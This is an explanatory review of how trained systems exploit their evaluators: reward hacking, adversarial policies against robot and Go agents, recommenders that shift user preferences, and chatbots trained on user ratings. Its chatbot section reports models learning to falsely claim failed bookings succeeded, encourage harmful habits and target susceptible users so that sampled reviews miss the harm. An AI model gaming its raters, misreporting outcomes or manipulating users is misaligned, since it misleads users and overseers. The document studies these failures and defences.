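An agent's training can exploit an evaluator without any outside attacker. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described a learning agent as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function. Training keeps searching for ways to earn more reward, while the reward function usually stays fixed. They added that a learned reward function with many inputs may be exploitable if it assigns extremely high values along even one dimension.

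"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot in several of its examples. If the robot earns a reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes, which takes a single action. If it earns a reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes and then clean them. This is multi-step reward hacking, since spilling something earns nothing and cleaning requires a mess. A check on single actions would have to flag the spill, because the cleaning is what the designer asked for.

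Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, were more specific about how an agent can exploit a learned reward. Researchers who attack an image classifier can feed it any picture they like, but an agent "would need to find a way to realize adversarial observation sequences in its environment". The agent can fool the reward model only with inputs from situations it can bring about, which rules out many that would otherwise work, such as a pattern of pixels that no series of actions could put on the screen.

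A 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues illustrates the problem. They trained a reward model for an Atari game from human feedback, froze it, and then trained a new agent on it from scratch. As training went on, the reward model's score kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

Freezing the reward model mattered because it prevented people from correcting errors that the agent had begun to exploit. Amodei and colleagues had listed a fixed, pre-trained reward as a possible defence when an agent can influence its own reward, but had warned that it might create other vulnerabilities. Leike and colleagues recommended continuing to collect human feedback during the agent's training so that people could make these corrections. They knew that learned rewards had succeeded in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robot control, but they still called the exploitation of errors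 in the reward possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

### Robots that win without standing up

Gleave and colleagues applied the same restriction to an outside attacker, whose only way to affect what the victim saw was to move its own simulated body. The victims were frozen, as the reward model had been.

The victims came from a public collection that Bansal and colleagues had released in 2018. They had learned by self-play, which here meant playing against randomly chosen older versions of their opponent, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Each robot observes the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. The study used four games:

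- In Kick and Defend, a humanoid robot takes a penalty kick against a goalkeeper.
- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to prevent it.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids compete in a round arena, and a robot wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

The adversary trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores and was less than 3% of the training time of any victim. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It could observe the victim's actions but had no access to the victim's network. The researchers trained five adversaries from different random starting points against each victim, kept the best one and had it play 1,000 games.

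| Game | What the adversary did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Lay on the ground in contorted positions | Won 86% of games; a normal blocker won 47% |
| Kick and Defend | Never stood up | Beat most victims more often than normal goalkeepers did |
| Sumo Humans, victim 1 | Knelt in the centre of the arena | The victim fell in 88% of games |
| Sumo Humans, victims 2 and 3 | Knelt in the centre of the arena | Won 62% and 45%, less than normal opponents |
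| Sumo Ants | No effective strategy | Performed poorly |

*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020), the lead researcher's plain-language account of the work, adds that the adversary never touched the victim in the first two games. The runner had an open path to the finish line and fell over on its own.

The adversary had to find particular positions that made this runner fall, and reach and hold them through ordinary movements. Lying down alone was not enough, since blockers that exerted no force presumably collapsed too, yet they almost never won.

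The sumo result depends partly on a rule change. Bansal and colleagues' original rules counted a game as a draw if a robot fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss for the robot that fell, so that an adversary could win without contact. Some of victim 1's losses might therefore have been draws under the rules it trained on.

The results also show that self-play hadn't brought the runner and its training partner to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. At equilibrium, no blocker could have beaten the runner more often than that partner did, but the adversary won 86% of the time. The runner had learned to play well against the kind of opponent it met in training, and those opponents had no incentive to lie on the floor. Training an adversary shows only that a victim can do at least this badly, so the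 adversaries' weak results against the second and third sumo victims don't prove that those victims were robust.

### What happened when the victim couldn't look

To test whether the adversary won through some unusual but effective form of blocking, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the victim. They replaced its observation of the opponent's position with a constant value typical of the start of a game, and left its policy unchanged.

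| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker, as one would expect, but against the adversary it went from losing 86% of its games to winning 99%. The adversary's position hurt the runner only through the runner's response to seeing it, not by physically blocking the way. The other games showed a similar but less clear pattern.

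A false reading of its opponent protected the masked runner. An ideal reasoner never does worse on average with more information, because it can ignore what doesn't help. The runner's network lacked this ability. Each joint position it observed helped it against normal opponents but also gave the adversary another way to influence it.

The test also showed that the policies have no fixed order of strength. The adversary beats the normal runner and loses to the masked runner, yet the masked runner does worse than the normal runner against a normal blocker. Gleave compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Such cycles are rare in real football, where professionals reliably beat amateurs. Self-play relies on the assumption that a policy able to beat its earlier opponents is better overall, and Gleave suggests that this may be why self-play left the victims vulnerable.

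Gleave and colleagues expected victims to be easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. They compared the two sumo games, in which the victim sees its opponent's joint positions as 24 numbers for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. The adversary won far less often in the ant game. This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because a four-legged robot is also harder to knock off balance, and comparing only two body types can't separate that effect from the effect of the number of joints.

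### Inside the victim's network

The researchers also recorded the victim network's activations, the values its internal units take as it processes an observation. They combined the activations from two layers of 64 units into a list of 128 numbers for each time step. They then fitted a statistical model to 20,000 time steps of play against a normal opponent, so they could calculate how probable any other set of activations would be in normal play.

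The adversary produced the least probable activations in the victim of any opponent. These activations were also more spread out than those produced by an opponent making random moves. This suggests a possible monitor that raises an alarm when the victim's activations become too improbable.

Such a monitor would have had trouble with false alarms. Random opponents produced activations only slightly more probable than the adversary's, although they hardly ever won except in Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, unfamiliar normal opponents produced activations as improbable as random ones did. A threshold low enough to ignore these opponents would have made the adversary hard to detect. Accumulating evidence over a game, as a CUSUM does, might have distinguished the adversary better, but the study didn't try this. It also didn't measure whether the activations became improbable while the victim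 could still avoid falling, so the detection lead is unknown.

The study didn't compare the victims' estimates of their chances with their actual results, so the evidence that they misjudged their situation comes from their behaviour. A later study of Go, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), measured the error directly in a program that estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% in games it almost always lost.

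### Retraining the victim

An obvious defence is to train the victim against its adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, this reduced the adversary's win rate to around 10%. But a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner equally against both, it kept most of that ability, although the normal blocker's win rate rose from just under half to 57%.

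They then repeated the whole attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and also beat the original runner, which they had never faced in training.

The new adversaries won differently, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign of progress, since confusing the runner from a distance apparently no longer worked. But they didn't repeat the masking test on the retrained runners, so their evidence is how the games looked. A runner that fails to step over a robot on the ground may also be misjudging what it sees.

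The victims lost for different reasons. The original runner clearly failed because of what it saw, and the penalty takers that lost to a goalkeeper lying on the ground very probably did too. The first sumo victim is a mixed case, because it fell while trying to tackle a kneeling opponent, and kneeling is also a sensible way to stay upright. The other two sumo victims did better against the adversary than against normal opponents, so their defeats reveal no special weakness. The retrained runners lost mainly because of a physical obstacle, which is closer to being outplayed.

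### What later studies added

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the attack on the runner with eight random starting points. The original method won only slightly more than 50% of games on average, barely better than a normal blocker. They attribute the difference from the published result to the choice of starting points. Choosing the best of five adversaries must also have raised the original figure of 86%. An attacker can do the same, so 86% is still a fair estimate of what a determined one can achieve. But a developer who trains one adversary and sees it fail has learned little about whether the victim is safe.

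Their own method won about 60% of games on average, and reached a 50% win rate after 11 million training steps instead of 20 million. It learns to predict the victim's next move, estimates how much that move depends on the adversary, and favours actions that would change it the most. Giving the attacker the victim's real network instead of a learned copy made almost no difference. Keeping a network's details secret therefore offers little protection if an attacker can watch the network play and knows what the network observes.

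Wu and colleagues also retrained the victim against their adversary. The retrained victim won more than 95% of its games against that adversary, but only 16% on average against a normal opponent. They suspected that the retraining had included too few normal games, which agrees with what Gleave and colleagues found when they mixed the opponents.

Some of the same researchers then dropped the assumption that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Many games break it, for example by penalising both players for a draw. An adversary that maximises only its own reward will avoid draws, even when forcing one would hurt the victim more than itself. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, therefore trained the adversary to maximise the difference

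V_adversary(s) − V_victim(s)

If the two players' rewards always add up to zero, this is twice the adversary's own value, so nothing changes. Otherwise, the adversary also gains by lowering the victim's reward. The method won more often than the original overall, and it worked in the strategy game StarCraft II as well as in the robot games.

In some cases, the new adversary won by exploiting unfair rules while barely influencing the victim's decisions. A high win rate therefore doesn't prove the victim misjudged anything. Without a test like the masked runner, a developer might retrain a victim whose judgement was fine and leave the unfair rules in place.

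*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) moved from retraining to a defence with a mathematical guarantee for two-player games. Attacks also improved. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained an imitation of the victim alongside the adversary to predict how the victim would act in situations the adversary hadn't tried yet. Their adversaries did better than earlier ones in all four robot games, and victims retrained against them also became more resistant to adversaries from other methods.

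Bui and colleagues also proved a limit on how differently a fixed victim can fare against two opponents that play alike. Let D be the largest KL divergence, in any state, between the two opponents' choices of action. Let H be the largest absolute value that any state has for the victim against the first opponent, and let γ be the factor by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay. The victim's expected reward against the two opponents then differs by at most

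γ · H · √(2 ln 2) · √D / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the value Gleave and colleagues used in training, this comes to about 117 · H · √D. To guarantee a difference of less than a tenth of H, D must stay below 0.0000007 bits, so the second opponent would have to play almost exactly like the first. The guarantee is weak mainly because 1/(1 − γ) equals 100, which allows for tiny differences at each step adding up over a long game. It is only an upper limit, though, and most of the robot victims still beat random opponents, which play nothing like normal ones.

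## Systems that change the users and data that judge them, 2020 to 2026

The adversaries that beat simulated robots faced frozen victims, but many evaluators change over time. People judge a recommender or chatbot through their clicks, ratings and further questions, and what it shows them can affect how they judge it next. Such a system can raise its score by doing better work or by changing the people who score it. Ordinary training can reward both, so this can happen without an attacker.

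### How a recommender can change its own judges

Suppose a video service tries to predict whether a user will pick a clip about sport or one about politics. She likes both equally, so even the best prediction is right only half the time. The service happens to put politics at the top more often, so she watches more of it and grows more interested. After some weeks she picks politics nine times out of ten, so always predicting politics is now right 90% of the time, up from 50% at the start. She also clicks more, which the company counts as satisfaction.

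One clip would hardly have changed the user's tastes, and each recommendation looked ordinary. The final measurement is also accurate, because she does want those clips.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* distinguishes a change in what users like from a change in who the users are. A news site that runs inflammatory articles may lose its moderate readers, and the remaining audience is easier to predict. Shifts that a system causes aren't always bad. When a good collision alarm predicts a crash, drivers brake and the crash doesn't happen.

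### Testing for the hidden incentive

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built two small tasks in which a learner can gain by changing its own future inputs. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises the error on that number to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first from the next step onward, so the total falls to about 1.25.

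The other task is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers trained the agent on immediate reward alone, so it should defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates, because that means giving up immediate reward to improve its future situation.

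Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings slightly. The rewards stayed the same, but the learners often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner's own updates still did not account for the later benefit of cooperating. But learners that happened to cooperate were already receiving that benefit when the learners were compared, so they were copied.

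Q-learning, a simpler method that estimates the reward for each action, failed without any population. In three of five runs it went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, and defection after defection, worth −0.5. That made cooperating look about as good as defecting. Training on immediate reward alone therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

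As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the later benefits of its actions went to another learner. This reduced failures to close to the level of ordinary training in both tasks, though groups of ten learners compared at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work in their simulated news recommender. Each article shown to a type of user increased that type's interest in the topic, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner and also changed the audience and its interests faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, the extra drift appeared only above 60% accuracy, so a test on a weak prototype could have missed it. The researchers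 built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows that a new training method can increase drift but not how common drift is on real news sites.

### Predicting and penalising changes in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argued that before deploying a recommender, designers should estimate how it will shift users' preferences. Their method trains a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose, so that it can estimate each user's next preferences from that history. The designers then simulate the user with the new recommender, adding each simulated choice to the history before predicting the next. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method must also assume a rule linking them to choices.

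To decide which shifts deserve concern, the study uses two reference points: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The second set roughly approximates the user's preferences without the recommender. The study then uses each set to score the items the user chose. A penalised recommender maximises the equally weighted sum of these two scores and ordinary engagement.

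The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They made simulated users with certain preferences more predictable, so a recommender could gain by shifting users' preferences in that direction.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
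| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without the penalty got the most engagement, but from items that users would originally have given a slightly negative value. Adding the penalty made that value positive but cut engagement by 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, though a company that earns money from engagement might disagree.

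These figures rely on the users' true preferences, which a real company wouldn't have. When the researchers instead trained and scored the long-term recommenders with the learned user model, the model still ranked them correctly, but its errors were uneven. It estimated a total score of 15.15 for the penalised recommender trained in simulation, close to the true 15.52, but 14.87 for the one trained with the true preferences, whose true score was 16.05.

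The user model gave 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender trained in simulation, more than double the true 3.36. The user model is itself an evaluator, and it overrated the system that changed users most, probably because that system moved them furthest from the behaviour in the user model's training data.

### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the same incentive in chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the bottom sixteenth.

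In therapy conversations, the simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful habits and rewarded it. In booking tasks, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error. In advice tasks, the user was undecided about something harmful, such as gambling, and tended to give higher ratings after going ahead with it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the habits, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and leave out the risks of the harmful act. Larger models, up to Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

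Most of these cases exploit a weakness the judge already has. The booking customer lacks information, but their standards never change. The advice task comes closest to changing the judge, because the reply leads to an act that leads to better ratings. These conversations lasted only two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. Their experiments do not show whether a chatbot would learn to change a user's standards over a long conversation.

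The chatbot also learned to target the users who rewarded harmful replies. When they made up only 2% of the therapy users, it behaved badly with them and properly with everyone else. In another version, half the users were susceptible and both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later messages. It acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

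Such targeting is hard to find by sampling. If harm occurs in 2% of conversations, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement) showed no difference between the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users and the original model.

Defences helped only in part. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned instead to talk customers out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

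Real users' ratings contributed to a similar failure in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Offline tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the model. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began a full rollback four days after the rollout started.

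The episode confirms that approval from real users can mislead a developer, but it does not show that ChatGPT had changed what those users wanted. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that training on human preferences increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring answers, so the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the raters. Researchers have also begun to measure models' effects on people directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tracks changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India.

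### When the questions and the audience change

A chatbot also influences what people ask next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that help users write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. For difficult requests, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model also produces excellent routine drafts more often, which encourages users to try something difficult next.

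For each model, 90 of 100 users make a second request. With the old model, 80 of them make another routine request and 10 make a difficult one. With the new model, 10 make another routine request and 80 make a difficult one. The success rate over both rounds is about 87% for the old model and 81% for the new one, although the new model is at least as good at both kinds of request. By the same logic, a model could raise its score by steering users towards routine requests.

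Giving both models the same requests removes this distortion. On the old model's second-round mix of requests, the new model would succeed 88% of the time, compared with 83% for the old one. But raters' standards can still change when the questions stay the same, and a fixed set of questions can miss a fault that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's offline tests did.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that can change who rates a model. People choose a model that suits their politics, the model learns from their ratings, and the result attracts more people like them. To test the learning step, the researchers trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, with 90% coming from Democrats for one model and 90% from Republicans for the other. On 160 new survey questions that divide the parties,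 the paired models gave different answers 41% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Some of those differences may be random variation in training, but the average difference went in the expected political direction in all five runs for each model.

In a smaller experiment with one run per setting, more feedback from the same audiences increased the disagreement. When all feedback came from the general population instead, the disagreement fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. The researchers then simulated the whole loop with 5,000 users and four models. Small initial differences grew if users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. Randomly reassigning the feedback among the models largely stopped this growth. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, political identity predicted which AI system people chose, but nobody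 has tested whether users would respond to the differences this training produced.

### By whose standards was the evaluator wrong?

An evaluator's estimate can be wrong only if there is a true value to compare it with. For a recommender or an assistant, that value depends on what the person wants, which the system may have changed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write the reward as R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event can have different values under different θ, and the system's actions can change θ.

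In the paper's main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100, so the total after three steps is +100. A recommender that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The paper argues that recommenders trained for long-term engagement have this kind of objective.

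One alternative is to judge everything by the person's final preferences, on the grounds that people often judge better in hindsight. But this gives the system even more reason to change those preferences. Bob the believer approves of the first video too, so converting him earns reward in a single step. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could catch advice that users later regret, but it has the same weakness if the product has by then changed what satisfies them.

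Judging by initial preferences protects the preferences Bob started with, but it can trap people in views they would otherwise outgrow. If Bob starts as a believer and later has doubts, the system should, by this standard, restore his belief. The standard can even give the system a reason to change someone's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. By his initial preferences, an assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

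A third answer is to use the preferences the person would have had without the system, which the recommender study tried to estimate with random recommendations. This allows for ordinary growth, but it gives no credit for improvements that only the system could bring about, such as those a good tutoring program aims for. It doesn't help Derek either, since without the assistant he would still want to be a poet. It also requires an estimate of how the person would have developed, which is hard to check.

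Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, under which a system may act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. They compare eight objectives in all and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The mathematics can't settle the choice, because the same numbers can describe influence that people would welcome. If the videos were music lessons that a reluctant pupil came to love, many people would side with the pupil's later self.

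Some failures are errors by both the user's earlier and later standards. A customer who believes a false claim that a booking exists would object by either standard on learning the truth, so a monitor can count the claim as an error. When tastes have changed, a stored baseline can show by how much, as it can with network traffic, but people still have to decide which changes count as harm.

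## Go programs that misread a position until it is lost, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, researchers found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, in almost every game. They were testing whether the simulated robots that fell over when an opponent lay on the floor had lost only because they were mediocre. Go suited this test because its programs had been stronger than any human for years. The rules of Go also decide who has won, so they provide a clear standard for whether an evaluator was wrong.

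### Why self-play was supposed to bring robustness

KataGo learned by self-play, and there were two reasons to expect this to remove serious weaknesses. First, a program that plays itself millions of times has an opponent that gains from each of its mistakes, so training should correct any mistake that is easy to exploit. For idealised forms of self-play, there are proofs that the players approach a Nash equilibrium. Second, KataGo became a strong player, and Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that rock-paper-scissors cycles, like those in the robots' results, become rarer in games like Go as players improve.

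*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* explains that the researchers chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems are vulnerable. They also knew that KataGo must have some weaknesses, because perfect play is infeasible in a game with about 10^172 possible positions.

### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

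KataGo's neural network takes a position as input and has two main outputs. The policy gives each possible next move a probability, and the value function estimates the chance of winning. A search then looks ahead from the current position. It follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, and the network evaluates that position. Each such step is a visit. On KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move c with the highest

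V̄(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V̄(c) is the average estimate over the positions examined so far after move c, and p(c) is the policy's probability for c. N counts the positions examined from the current one onward, n(c) counts those after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with high average estimates so far. The second favours moves that have a high policy probability but that the search has rarely tried. KataGo then usually plays the move with the most visits.

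The network's policy guides the search, and its value function evaluates the positions the search reaches. If the value function is wrong about all of those positions, averaging more evaluations doesn't correct the error. The search has to go deep enough to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, such as one in which the capture has already happened.

During self-play, KataGo trains its policy to imitate its search results and its value function to predict who wins. Without search, the 2022 version played about as well as a weak professional. The researchers estimate that it was superhuman with about 128 or more visits per move.

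### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass. The researchers could run the victim's network on any position but did not use its weights. They started the adversary from random weights and trained it on games against a frozen copy of KataGo.

The adversary also searched ahead, but at the victim's turns its search sampled a move from the victim's own policy instead of assuming good play. It could therefore find moves that work against KataGo even if a competent human would refute them. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full program, so training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough.

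The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power that KataGo had used. It secured one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost its territory in the final count because of the scattered stones. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but KataGo lost by 86 points one move later.

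Some people suggested that KataGo had only played as humans do, since human players agree to remove hopeless stones before scoring. The researchers replied that KataGo had trained on the computer rules used in the test, and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result. The first adversary lost every game against this defended version, so the researchers trained a second one.

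### A ring of stones

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures it. A Go expert on the team annotated a typical game, in which the adversary played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

White opens with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo, playing Black, estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human in Black's place would also have a large advantage. At move 20, White starts a small group in one quarter of the board. Players would normally consider this group dead, meaning that Black can eventually capture it. Elsewhere, White stays near the edges and leaves the centre to Black. Black's stones gradually surround the small group and join up to form a ring.

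At move 74, White begins to surround the ring from outside, which takes more than 100 moves. The ring now lies between White's stones inside and outside it. Black, played by KataGo, can still save the ring and win by a huge margin. The expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might find the right move, but KataGo plays elsewhere. White's move 189 closes the last way out, and Black loses the ring. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black cannot recover.

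All of White's moves were legal, and KataGo's input showed every stone correctly. A check that rated White's moves one at a time would have found many weak ones, but weak moves by an opponent are no reason for alarm.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network misjudges rings because it counts the same liberties several times and so rates the ring as very safe. Information about liberties may spread through the network from stone to stone, and on a ring it could travel all the way round without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point. The researchers found supporting evidence by comparing positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that a ring was closed in one and broken in the other, while the best move and the fate of every group stayed the same. Many versions of KataGo gave the two positions dramatically different evaluations.

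| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Undefended | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Undefended | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary used 600 visits throughout, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

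The adversary itself plays badly. It reached only a novice's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so cycles that were expected to disappear with skill still exist far above human level.

People can also use the strategy. After studying the adversary's games, the expert won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest KataGo-based bot on the server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The same approach worked against Leela Zero, a different Go program, so an attacker could develop the strategy on a public program and use it against a private one.

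Lan and colleagues used an attack closer to a single-input perturbation, adding two moves to a position to make KataGo play badly. This worked when KataGo searched fewer than 50 visits. Because the network also takes recent moves as input, the altered position implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. The adversary with the ring strategy, by contrast, has to reach its positions through replies that KataGo actually makes, and it still wins when KataGo searches far more than 50 visits.

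### What the estimates showed during the game

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before White captured the ring.

The estimates were poor predictors of the final result much earlier. The researchers calculated a prediction loss, −ln(q), where q is the estimated probability of the actual result. A 99% estimate that KataGo will win gives a loss of 0.01 if it wins and 4.6 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.06 if such estimates are right 99% of the time. In games the adversary won, the loss was above the level of ordinary self-play for most of the game and came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

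KataGo's position can still be winnable when its prediction loss is high early in the game. In the annotated game, Black could have won with good play until move 189. The estimate was wrong as a forecast of KataGo's own later play, which is what it was trained to predict.

A live monitor can't use the prediction loss, because nobody can calculate it until the game is over, but an operator could use it between games. If the 99% estimates were accurate, KataGo would lose three such games in a row about one time in a million. Two or three defeats would therefore be enough to show that something was wrong.

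KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was available during play, but it collapsed too late to help. The expert took 25 lost games from each of two match-ups and counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the capture. The average was 6.4 moves when KataGo used 1,600 visits and 8.4 when it used 10 million. An alarm triggered by the collapse would often have come one move before the capture, and five to seven moves after KataGo's last chance to win.

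The adversary learned to lengthen this gap during training. Midway through, its traps often left the victim a chance to escape right up to the capture, and they failed against a victim that searched with 4,096 visits. Successful attacks on that victim seemed to need at least three moves between the decisive mistake and the capture. Towards the end of training, the adversary produced longer gaps and began to win consistently against search. It wasn't programmed to do this, but learned to because training rewarded wins and the longer traps won.

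The adversary's own value function was another signal available during play. It changed more slowly than KataGo's and was less confident, so a large disagreement between the two could have served as a warning, but a defender would need an evaluator already trained on such games. Inside KataGo's network, two or three of the 256 channels in one late layer responded strongly to closed rings. A monitor could watch these channels, but they also respond, more weakly, to rings that are in no danger, and the researchers found them only because they already knew that rings were the problem.

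A monitor could also have repeated the evaluation with a deeper search. The expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of them at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000. A monitor could run this check without knowing about rings, but the deepest search takes about 300 times as many visits as the original.

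### Three attempts at a defence

After the attack became public, Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training. From December 2022, about 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions in which the attack was already under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against one version that used only 32 visits of search.

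In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. Retraining raised the original attack's win rate against KataGo's new networks from 0% back up to 92%, with only a slight change of strategy. Against the May 2024 network, the strongest retrained attack won 75% of games when the network searched with 4,096 visits, and still won 56% when it used 65,536.

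They also found an attack that did not involve rings. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, and a group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the moves it forbids. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but far fewer when KataGo searched much more. After Wu added examples of the attack to the training data, the attack won none of 200 games.

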